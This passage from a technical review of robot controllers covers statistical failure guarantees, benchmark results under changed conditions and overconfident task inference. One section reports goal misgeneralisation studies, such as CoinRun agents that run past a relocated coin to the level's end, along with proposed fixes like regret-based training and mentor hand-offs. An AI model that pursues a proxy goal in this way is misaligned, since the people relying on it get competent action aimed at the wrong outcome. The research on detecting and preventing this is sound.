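More training environments hardly change the ground vehicle's true failure rate, but they bring the guarantee much closer to it. The grasping guarantee is looser, though the penalty seems to have improved the controller as well. The same network failed on about 22% of the test objects when trained without the penalty, compared with 18.0% when trained with it.

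The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its success rate is only about 72%, so the flights are consistent with the guaranteed 88.6% but can't confirm it. The training environments were simulated, so the guarantee covers the real flights only if the simulator was accurate.

A separate test can give a much stronger guarantee when failures are rare. If a finished controller passed all of 1,000 new tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.46% at the same 99% confidence. In the worked example, the PAC-Bayes penalty alone is 7.2 percentage points. PAC-Bayes control is most useful when new environments are scarce and the designer wants to use all of them for training.

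Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, obtained tighter results with a different form of the bound:

C_D(P) ≤ ( √(C_S(P) + R) + √R )²

where R is the expression under the square root in the first theorem. With the numbers from the worked example it gives 13.2%. They also trained the prior on a separate set of environments, so that P had less far to move. For a simulated car weaving through highway traffic, the bound on cost was 16.23% and the measured cost was 14.44% with disturbances to the car's motion. For a simulated drone in wind, the figures were 19.7% and 19.0%.

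The cost of a drive is the share of its ten manoeuvres that the car doesn't complete before a collision. A crash on the last manoeuvre gives a cost of only 0.1, so the share of drives that end in a crash can be well above 16.23%.

A more recent method needs less data for a certificate. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a recursive procedure in which the researchers train a controller, freeze it, record 100 episodes and split the recordings into parts. The first part gives a rough predictor of the controller's return and a loose bound on the predictor's error. Each later part improves the predictor, using the previous predictor as the prior. At each of these steps, the method bounds only the difference between the new error and a scaled-down version of the previous error. This difference varies less than the error itself,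 so the same amount of data gives a tighter bound.

In tests on a simulated humanoid, the method with six parts gave bounds as tight as non-recursive methods did with twice as much data. But Tasdighi and colleagues bound the error in predicting a controller's return, not how often it fails, so a controller that reliably falls over could have a very tight bound. Their tests also covered only simulated locomotion, with no new tasks.

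None of these experiments used a meta-learned controller, and Majumdar and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Their theorem allows a controller's actions to depend on everything it has observed so far, so in principle it could cover a controller like RL². Each new task would count as one environment, and the controller's attempts to adapt would be part of the episode. The difficulty would be keeping the penalty small for a large network.

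### Averages and unchanged conditions

The test-based bounds on success rates and the PAC-Bayes bounds on cost both apply to an average, so a controller with a guaranteed failure rate below 4% could still fail every time on a few tasks.

It is possible to bound the bad tail directly, but this takes more data. Vincent and colleagues do so for graded scores, such as total reward, by bounding the whole distribution of scores. In a simpler and slightly looser version of their method, the share of new tasks that score below any given level is, with 95% confidence, at most the share in the test plus

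√( ln 20 / 2n )

For 74 tasks, the added margin is 14 points. Even if every tested task went well, up to 14% of new tasks could get the worst possible score, so the test would give no useful guarantee about the worst tenth of tasks, which CVaR at the 10% level measures. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 600 tasks. The zero-failure bound for 74 tasks is only 4.0% because it covers a single definition of failure, which the evaluator must choose in advance.

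The bounds also assume that tasks in deployment come from the same distribution as the tasks used to derive the guarantee. If they don't, the cost can exceed the bound. Gurgen and colleagues trained a second highway planner without disturbances and without allowing for them in its planned paths. Its bound was 16.66%, and its measured cost was 15.78% without disturbances but 17.38% with them. Their main planner avoids this problem by calculating in advance how far disturbances of a given size can push the car off each path, and counting a collision anywhere in that region as a failure. This protects it against disturbances up to that size, but the traffic must still come from the training distribution.

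Majumdar and colleagues relax the assumption in another way, by guaranteeing results for every distribution within a chosen divergence from the training one. They tested this on the ground vehicle with obstacles whose radius was 0.11 m larger on average. With 5,000 training environments, the method guaranteed a failure rate of at most 19.7%, and the measured rate was 8.2%. The designer has to know how large the change could be, and the method can't cover tasks that had zero probability under the training distribution. If deployment includes lifting and every training task was pushing, the divergence is infinite and there is no bound.

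It is also hard to guess which changes are harmless. Vincent and colleagues tested policies for five simulated tasks after changing only the colours in the scene. The policy that handled a can and the one that handled a square part became much worse, while the other three were largely unaffected. The researchers could not explain the difference and recommend testing directly in the new conditions.

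## How far does success fall when the tasks change?

The bounds above do not cover tasks from a different distribution. Researchers test a controller on such tasks by changing the original ones and measuring how its performance differs. For a meta-learned controller, the simplest change is to widen the range of one quantity, such as the distance to the target.

### Targets outside the training range

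*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that must find a hidden target and receives a reward only when it reaches it. All the training targets lie within one region. The controller learns to search that region efficiently and then go straight back to the target in the next episode. When the target lies slightly outside the region, the search fails, and the controller cannot adapt because it never receives the reward that would identify its task.

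They also analyse a simplified version of the problem. In each episode the robot ends up at location g with probability d(g), so it takes 1/d(g) episodes on average to find a target there. Training minimises

Σ p(g) / d(g)

where p(g) is the share of training tasks with the target at g. The best search visits each location in proportion to √p(g), so it rarely goes where targets are rare. Suppose there are ten near locations and ten far ones, and 99% of training targets are near. The table compares the best search for that distribution with one that covers all 20 locations equally.

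| Average episodes needed (hypothetical) | Best search for training | Even search |
|---|---|---|
| Near target | 11 | 20 |
| Far target | 110 | 20 |
| Training distribution (1% far) | 12 | 20 |
| Shifted distribution (50% far) | 60 | 20 |

The specialised search is clearly better than the even search on the training distribution, but takes three times as long after the shift. If no training target is far away, the search that does best in training never goes far, so its expected time to find a far target is infinite.

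Ajay and colleagues' method, DiAMetR, prepares for such shifts by training several controllers, each for a different size of shift:

1. Train an ordinary controller, a version of RL², on the training tasks and record its experience.
2. Fit a model that condenses the experience from each task into a short vector, z, and predicts the task's rewards or dynamics from z. New values of z then produce imagined tasks, such as targets outside the training region.
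3. Choose a limit ε and train a new controller against an adversary. The adversary shifts the distribution of z towards tasks on which the controller does badly, but the KL divergence between the training distribution and the shifted one must stay below ε.
4. Repeat step 3 with larger limits.
5. In meta-testing, pick one of the controllers, run it for several episodes on a task, and record the return. Pick again for the next task, favouring controllers with higher returns so far.

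If the new distribution contains only familiar tasks in different proportions, the adversary can simply reweight the training tasks, and step 2 is unnecessary.

Ajay and colleagues ran tests in four simulated environments: a four-legged robot walking to a target, a simple vehicle navigating in wind, a gripper locating an object, and an arm pushing a block. They drew test tasks from successive bands of target location or wind speed, some beyond the training range. Across four training runs of each method, DiAMetR's returns fell as the shift grew, but much more slowly than those of RL², VariBAD and HyperX (a method for problems that need more exploration). DiAMetR also matched or beat them on the training distribution. A single controller trained for the largest shift did worse when the actual shift was small, because preparing for such a wide range of tasks slows adaptation to ordinary ones.

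DiAMetR needs up to 250 rounds of practice on the new distribution to choose its controller. The other methods got 250 rounds of extra training, so the comparison is fair, but a robot in use may not have that many attempts. DiAMetR also chooses one controller for the whole new distribution, based on average return. This suits a robot that has moved to a new site better than one that meets a single strange task.

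Returns also don't distinguish a slow search from a crash. *OCCAM* (Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor, 2024) counts crashes separately. The system tunes the settings of existing controllers for a race car, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. A meta-learned network predicts how well each setting will work, and a Kalman filter, which updates estimates from noisy measurements, corrects the predictions every few seconds of operation. The simulated tests covered 15 sets of physical properties, such as mass and friction, outside the training range, with several tasks and eight random seeds. After a crash, the reward was zero for the rest of the run.

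OCCAM outperformed every alternative on all three robots and adapted after 10 to 20 seconds of data. One alternative was a version of OCCAM that used the recent history but never corrected its predictions. This result supports the view that a network with fixed weights performs worse outside its training range than a method that fits itself to new data. However, the task was to tune a handful of settings, which is much easier than learning a new skill.

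### New kinds of manipulation task

Changing a target's location or a robot's mass leaves the job itself the same. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for larger changes, with 50 simulated jobs for one robot arm, such as closing a door or pulling a lever. Each job is a family of many tasks with different object and goal positions.

A controller trains on ten families of tasks in ML10 and 45 in ML45, then adapts to five others in each. It has to work out by trial and error which family it faces and where the goal is. Yu and colleagues chose training families to resemble the held-out ones, so the test is easier than one with unrelated tasks. The table gives average success rates from ten training runs, taken from the 2021 revision of the paper.

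| Method | ML10 training | ML10 held-out | ML45 training | ML45 held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

These rates are somewhat generous because they average the maximum success rate for each task. RL² is by far the best method on the training families, but in ML10 its success rate is 51 points lower on the held-out families, where it is only four points ahead of MAML. A method with a small drop may still perform poorly. In ML45, MAML loses less than one point, but it succeeds in only about 40% of trials on the training families. PEARL does better on the five held-out families in ML45 than on the training ones, presumably because the held-out families happen to be easier.

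With only five held-out families, RL² could average 35.8% success and still always fail on some of them. More recent results suggest that different methods suit different families. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods by held-out success throughout training, and gives mean ranks for three of the ML10 families. A different method ranks best on each: GLiBRL, the paper's own method, on closing a door, RL² on opening a drawer, and ECET on pulling a lever. AMAGO and TrMRL, which use transformers (the type of network behind language models) to adapt from recent experience, come first on none of the three. The ranks don't show how much success rates differ, but averaging over the families would hide the change in order.

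McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's reward functions had changed without documentation, and that later papers compared results from the two versions even though those results are not comparable. They reran MAML and RL² with each version, using ten training runs. Each controller had ten episodes to adapt, then three scored episodes for each goal position.

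MAML's held-out success did not differ significantly between the two versions, but RL² did much worse with the older one. McLean and colleagues think the cause is the scale of the rewards, which RL² uses to help infer its task. In one family, the maximum reward per step was about 1,200 in the older version and 10 in the newer one. Rescaling the rewards can therefore disable this kind of controller even when the task itself stays the same.

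McLean and colleagues describe the overall performance of both methods as modest. MAML performed about equally well with 10, 25 or 45 training families. Current methods do better on ML1, a version of the benchmark with a single family in which only the positions change. The contrast suggests that a controller's success with new positions is weak evidence that it can learn a new job.

### Changes to familiar scenes

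Recent tests under changed conditions mostly use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which researchers usually fine-tune on demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks. The results therefore show how well a fixed network generalises, not how well it adapts.

LIBERO's own tests only shift the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to five things: the objects' colour, texture and size; their positions; the wording of the instruction; the task itself, with a new target or action; and the background. They kept every altered task physically possible and ran 50 episodes of each on three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

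OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all succeed more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO, but their success rates fall sharply when the object positions or the task change. When objects are in new positions in LIBERO's "goal" group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 score 0% and π0.5 scores 38%. These drops are far too large to be sampling error. Even for a single task, 50 failures in 50 independent episodes would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 6%.

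Zhou and colleagues also moved an object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time when it was moved more than 0.2 units (20 cm if the simulator uses metres, as simulators usually do). π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

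In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with finer control over the changes. They varied seven factors one at a time and generated 2,000 altered versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks for each. The table gives the success rates of two of the models.

| Factor | What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard LIBERO | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, moved 15–75° around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 15.8% | 59.7% |
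| Robot | Starting joint positions shifted by 0.1–0.5 (presumably radians, so about 6–29°) | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | Textures of the room or table | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | Blur or fog, at five strengths | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 70.4% | 77.1% |

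Changes to the camera and the robot's starting position reduce success the most. Averaged over the ten models, success falls by 62 points when the camera changes and 60 when the starting position changes, compared with 23 for the background. Three models with standard scores of about 95%, including π0, fall below 30% when the camera changes.

The standard score is also a poor guide to which model will perform best when conditions change. π0 beats a related model, π0-FAST, by almost nine points on standard LIBERO, but with a different camera view π0-FAST succeeds in 66.4% of trials and π0 in 15.8%. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by only two points on the standard tasks but by 55 points when the camera view changes.

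Some of these differences come from the hardware. Fei and colleagues altered only the camera that views the scene from outside, and OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. Under the same changes, the version with the wrist camera scores 59.7% and a version without it scores 16.8%. The wrist camera also helps when the lighting changes, since its close-up view changes less. This is one of the more useful findings for engineers, because adding a camera is easier than retraining a model to understand space better.

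The reassuring figures for reworded instructions are misleading, because a model that ignores its instruction will be robust to changes in the wording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. They then changed the goal within the same scene, for instance by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The models mostly kept fetching the original object, and their success fell almost to zero. The layout figures are also misleading, because they combine two different tests. Several models did nearly as well with extra objects on the table, but much worse when the target itself had moved.

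### Several changes at once

A new workplace is likely to differ from the training scenes in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues therefore also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 trials for each combination. If two changes act independently, each should reduce the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present:

expected rate with both = (rate with first × rate with second) / rate with neither

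Suppose a model succeeds in 97% of standard trials, 60% with a new camera position and 80% with a blurred image. If the two changes affect success independently, the expected rate with both is 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.97, or 49%. Fei and colleagues used an equivalent measure, the covariance between the two changes among successful trials, and found it consistently negative. Success with both changes was therefore lower than independence predicts, so testing each change separately would overstate the model's reliability.

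LIBERO-X, which Wang and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, has five levels, each keeping the earlier changes and adding more. They fine-tuned five VLAs on new demonstrations and ran ten trials per task, with a time limit of 1.1 times the average human time. The table shows three of the five models.

| Level | What is added | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T-N1.5 | π0.5 |
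|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object positions | 29.0% | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 17.6% | 32.9% | 53.2% |
| 3 | Objects swapped, irrelevant objects added | 8.8% | 18.7% | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 6.4% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 4.2% | 9.7% | 18.0% |

The average success rate of all five models falls from 39.4% to 8.2%. Rearranging the objects at level 3 causes the largest single drop, 12.7 points on average. At level 4, π0.5 succeeds in 28.9% of trials with confusingly similar objects but 7.2% with objects it has never seen.

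Success is low even at level 1, where the scenes closely resemble the training ones. This is probably due in part to too little training data, since the training set has only 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, or about four per task. The relative fall is more informative than the absolute rates. At level 5, π0.5's success rate is 28% of its level 1 rate, and OpenVLA-OFT's is 14%. Success improves as the time limit rises to about 1.3 times the human time and then levels off, so the strict limit isn't the main problem.

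### Are the tests too harsh?

Some of these changes are larger than most robots would encounter. A knock might turn a factory camera by a few degrees, but the camera is unlikely to move 75° around the scene unnoticed. The camera figures average over small and large changes, so they can't show how much movement a model tolerates. Fei and colleagues divide their tasks into five levels of difficulty, but they base the levels on how many of four models succeed, so a level doesn't correspond to any particular distance or angle.

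To make the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark harder, Fei and colleagues removed the tasks that all or most models could solve, which cut the set from 14,000 altered tasks to 10,030. Most results changed little. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes is 59.7% on the full set and 56.4% on the reduced one.

Other changes are ordinary. Objects on a kitchen table will often be 20 cm from where they were yesterday, and a robot arm may start a job from wherever it finished the last one. Poor results under these conditions matter for almost any robot used outside a fixed production line.

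Another reply is that developers can train for the changes they expect. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, image noise and extra objects. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% for camera changes.

The gain was largest where the training data was closest to the test. The new camera angles were only 5° away from the test angles, so the test views were no longer very unfamiliar. The new data did not vary the robot's starting position, and success under that change rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Varied training data therefore seems to work mainly by making particular changes familiar, so the designer has to anticipate them.

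Wang and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT after training on LIBERO-Plus data. It scored 0.9% at level 1 of LIBERO-X, compared with 29.0% after training on their own much smaller LIBERO-X dataset. They attribute the low score to the LIBERO-Plus demonstrations, which repeat the same arm movements in scenes that differ only in appearance. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the LIBERO-X dataset also includes tasks and scenes much closer to those in the test. It does show that a model can learn to handle thousands of variations and still fail almost completely in a new set of scenes.

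Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests, which date from 2024 and 2025. π0.5 already improves considerably on π0, scoring 65.2% at level 1 of LIBERO-X compared with 29.4%. Wang and colleagues credit its broader training, which includes internet data and practice at planning subtasks. But at level 5, π0.5 still fails in more than four out of five trials, succeeding in 18.0% compared with 5.1% for π0.

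## Why does a controller act confidently on the wrong task?

Some of the robots in these tests moved competently while doing the wrong task, such as the VLAs that kept fetching alphabet soup when the instruction was to fetch tomato sauce. A meta-learned controller can fail in a similar way if it infers the wrong task from its cue. Its encoder estimates a task from every cue, even if the cue shows a task that wasn't in training, and the rest of the controller acts on that estimate. Matsushima and colleagues warn that a robot may "perform wrong with confidence" when its demonstration is improper or ambiguous.

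A success rate also gives the controller no reason to stop. Stopping scores zero, the same as a failed attempt, so even an attempt with a 5% chance of success raises the average. Suppose instead that a success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0 and a failed attempt costs c. Attempting a task with success probability p is then worthwhile only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, the robot should attempt the task only when its chance of success is above 80%. An average success rate counts a failure as no worse than not trying, so a robot scored this way gains nothing by stopping. Imitation training doesn't teach stopping either, because every demonstration shows a robot carrying out a task.

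### A cue from a third task

Suppose a controller has learned two tasks, which are equally common. In task 1 it pushes a teddy bear and leaves a chess piece alone, and in task 2 it pushes the chess piece. It now receives a video of an arm lifting the bear, which is a third task. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each known task:

P(task | cue) = P(cue | task) × P(task) / P(cue)

P(cue | task) is the likelihood, or how probable the cue would be if that were the task. P(cue) is the sum of P(cue | task) × P(task) over the known tasks.

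Neither pushing task would often produce a video like this, but task 1 fits slightly better because the arm touches the bear. Suppose the likelihood is 0.002 under task 1 and 0.0001 under task 2. The total probability of the video is 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00105. The probability of task 1 given the video is then 0.001 / 0.00105, or 95%, so the controller pushes the bear.

The 95% means only that task 1 explains the cue 20 times better than task 2. Dividing by the total forces the two probabilities to add up to 100%, however badly both tasks fit. The exact belief update that Li and colleagues use also divides by the total over a fixed set of tasks, so it can't assign any probability to a task outside the set.

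More evidence can make the error worse. If a second video of lifting has the same likelihoods as the first, the probability of task 1 rises to 99.75%.

The obvious repair is to add a third option, "none of these", with a prior probability of, say, 5%. The designer then has to guess how likely each cue is under an unknown task. If there are 20 possible cues and an unknown task is equally likely to produce any of them, the controller assigns "none of these" a 71% probability after seeing the lifting video. With 200 possible cues, it assigns only 20% and still favours pushing the bear.

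### Ambiguous cues and unfamiliar tasks

The table compares the lifting video with three other hypothetical cues.

| Cue | Likelihood, task 1 | Likelihood, task 2 | Probability of task 1 | Total likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video of task 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% | 0.21 |
| Arm pushes both objects | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Arm lifts the bear | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 95% | 0.00105 |
| Arm waves above the table | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.001 |

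An ambiguous cue spreads the posterior (the probabilities after the cue) over several tasks, while an unfamiliar cue has a low total likelihood. An alarm based only on the spread would treat the lifting video exactly like a clear demonstration, although the video's total likelihood is 200 times lower. An alarm based only on the total likelihood would miss the ambiguous video, in which the arm pushes both objects.

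Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, compute the two signals separately. Their method, LUMA, is for regression, which means predicting numbers rather than controlling a robot. It approximates a neural network by a linear model with a Gaussian distribution over its weights, so that both signals have exact formulas. For K measurements y of a single quantity, the negative log-likelihood is

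½ [ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + ln det Σ + K ln 2π ]

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance that the model predicts before it sees the measurements. A high value indicates an unfamiliar task. The variance of the predictions after adapting indicates ambiguity.

The model's variance can stay small even when the misfit is large. Suppose every training task is a straight line through the origin, with a slope drawn from a standard normal distribution, and measurements have an error of about 0.1. The model receives two points from a new task, at x = 1 and x = −1. If the measured heights are 1 and −1, it infers a slope of about 1, give or take 0.07. If the heights are 1 and 1, no line through the origin fits, but the model infers a slope of 0, again give or take 0.07. The uncertainty is the same because the variance in a model of this kind depends on where the measurements are taken, not on their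 values. The misfit, which is the first term in the brackets, is about 1 in the first case and 200 in the second.

Total likelihood is a less clear signal for a robot that learns from video. A new tablecloth could make a video of a familiar task improbable, and a small but crucial change might barely affect the likelihood.

### Several answers to one ambiguous cue

Many controllers, including MIL and TecNets, reduce the cue to a single estimate of the task. If the cue is ambiguous, the estimate can be a compromise that suits none of the possible tasks. Suppose the arm should move left (−1) for one task and right (+1) for the other, and the cue fits both equally well. The expected squared error of an action a is

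½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

which is lowest at a = 0. Imitation training would therefore teach the arm to move between the two objects and push neither. Choosing a side would succeed half the time, but its expected squared error is twice as large.

Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, changed MAML so that it produces several candidate answers. Their method, PLATIPUS, learns a distribution over starting parameters instead of a single starting point. In meta-testing it works as follows:

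1. Shift the mean of that distribution with a gradient step on the cue.
2. Draw starting parameters from the shifted distribution, which amounts to adding noise of a learned size.
3. Adapt from there with ordinary MAML steps on the cue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get more candidates.

Meta-training has to make the noise useful. For each task, it uses two distributions over starting parameters, one given the cue and the other given fresh data from the same task. It minimises the loss on the fresh data plus the KL divergence between the two distributions. This penalty pushes the cue-based distribution to cover starting parameters that would suit the true task, even when the cue alone doesn't identify the task.

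Finn, Xu and Levine tested this on photographs of faces. In each training task, the positive examples shared two attributes, such as wearing a hat. In the ambiguous test tasks, the five positive examples shared three attributes. Any two of the three could define the task, so there were three possible tasks. Coverage is the average number of these that at least one sampled classifier represents.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage (out of 3) |
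|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0% | 1.00 |
| MAML with added noise | 84.3% | 1.89 |
| PLATIPUS, low penalty weight | 88.3% | 1.59 |
| PLATIPUS, high penalty weight | 87.8% | 1.94 |

PLATIPUS covers nearly twice as many possibilities as MAML at almost the same accuracy, but it still misses one of the three on average. Disagreement among the samples can also show where more information would help. In a curve-fitting test, taking measurements where PLATIPUS's samples differed most reduced its error faster than taking random measurements did for MAML. A robot could ask for a second demonstration when its candidates would push different objects.

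Finn and colleagues describe their variance estimate as relatively poor, and note that it may work less well when some tasks are more ambiguous than others. Sampling also doesn't solve the problem of the third task, because if every candidate comes from a controller that has only learned to push, they could all push the bear.

### Right skills, wrong goal

A controller can also pursue the wrong goal because of what it learned in training, even when the cue is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. This can happen with an entirely correct reward, but it requires a proxy, meaning another goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but not later.

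Langosco and colleagues' main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million timesteps, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

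These agents are not meta-learned. Each is a fixed network without memory that sees only the current image, so it can't adapt to a level. But a meta-learned controller could also learn a proxy that fits all its training tasks.

The training levels also fit goals other than "reach the coin" and "go to the end". Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The actor, which chooses the agent's moves, and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same levels.

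In a maze experiment, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the learning algorithm.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on only one goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair.

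The agents behaved predictably. A single score per object, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's results, correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so it would be risky to guess from one experiment which feature another agent will follow.

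### How many distinguishing examples does training need?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins in the rest of it.

The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy varies between problems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may not be enough. Let α be the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, and let returns range from 0 to 1. A controller that always follows the proxy loses at most α from its average return. With α = 1%, it can come within 0.01 of the best possible average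 while pursuing the wrong goal in every level. Training that stops that close to the best average may therefore never correct the controller's goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in grid mazes with a simulated mouse. In one environment, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and ordinary training produced mice that went to that corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. In another environment, the figure was about 1%.

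Their remedy is to train on levels with high regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − controller's return

A program looks for levels where this gap is large, and the controller trains on those. Choosing hard tasks by regret rather than low return avoids the problem Greenberg and colleagues raised about worst cases that are bad whatever the controller does. If nothing can reach the cheese, the return and the regret are both zero, so the program doesn't select the level for training.

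Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a controller whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible can't lose much by following a proxy in any level the program could choose. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, all their regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. But calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown in practice. In a more complicated environment with keys and chests, one method that estimated this return from past attempts did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

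### Can uncertainty estimates catch the wrong goal?

If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training level, more levels of the same kind don't help a learner tell them apart. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner starts out 90% sure that the goal is "go right" and 10% sure that it is "reach the coin". After 100,000 such levels it is still 90% sure of "go right", and testing it on held-out levels of the same kind can't reveal that this confidence is misplaced. If it then saw one expert run in a level where the two goals call for different behaviour, and that run had a likelihood of 0.05 under "go right" and 0.9 under "reach the coin", its confidence in "go right" would fall to 33%.

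A real network may not represent the second goal at all. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and check whether they disagree. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour across several training runs, so networks trained this way would probably agree on running past the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's uncertainty could warn of the failure in CoinRun. When the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the next action. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities of the agent's actions, each on 1,000 levels.

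The agent did better with any of the five measures than with no help, but it mostly requested help at the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Requesting help equally often but at random moments worked significantly better than using these measures. Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. When it used the agent's internal features, it did better than the action-based measures but only about as well as random requests, and its alarms showed no correlation with the misplaced coin.

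Two helpers were trained directly on the test levels to find out what a good rule for deciding when the expert should take over could achieve. The helper that received the raw image called the expert in 11.4% of timesteps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received only the agent's internal features called the expert less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), apparently because it had learned to request help near ledges.

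Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the second helper might have failed to use information that the state contained. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin had some influence on those agents. But a weak representation of the coin is little use for a warning if the agent's uncertainty doesn't rise when the coin is in the wrong place.

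The missing information has to come from somewhere else. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to pursue the coin after it continued learning, without reward, on levels with randomly placed coins. These levels give the agent examples in which the two goals call for different behavior, but the designer must first collect them from the new environment. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that don't have such examples. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, tests whether an agent can learn when to hand over control to an expert if it never encounters the expert or the changed environment during training.

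## Can uncertainty about the task warn of failure?

A robot that can hand over control or ask for help needs a signal that something is wrong. If it learns its task from a demonstration, it could use its uncertainty about which task the demonstration shows. Matsushima and colleagues proposed this signal for meta-imitation learning in 2020 and knew of no earlier discussion of it in that field. Previous work on safe imitation had dealt with robots that do a single job, where engineers can predict the likely mistakes. Predicting mistakes is much harder for a robot that takes on many tasks, so a warning before it moves would be useful.

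### How PETNet works

Their controller, PETNet, consists of two neural networks. The encoder receives the first and last frames of the cue video and returns ten means and ten variances, which describe a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over a task variable of ten numbers. The control network takes a task variable, the current camera image and the arm's joint readings, and outputs a torque for each joint. Meta-training repeats these steps on batches of tasks:

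1. Take two demonstrations of a task and use one as the cue.
2. Encode the cue as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the ten numbers.
3. Draw a task variable z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
4. Predict the actions in the second demonstration from z, and measure the squared error.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce that error.

In meta-testing, the encoder calculates the mean μ and the variance σ² from the cue before the robot starts. The control network receives μ without added noise, and σ² serves as the measure of task uncertainty.

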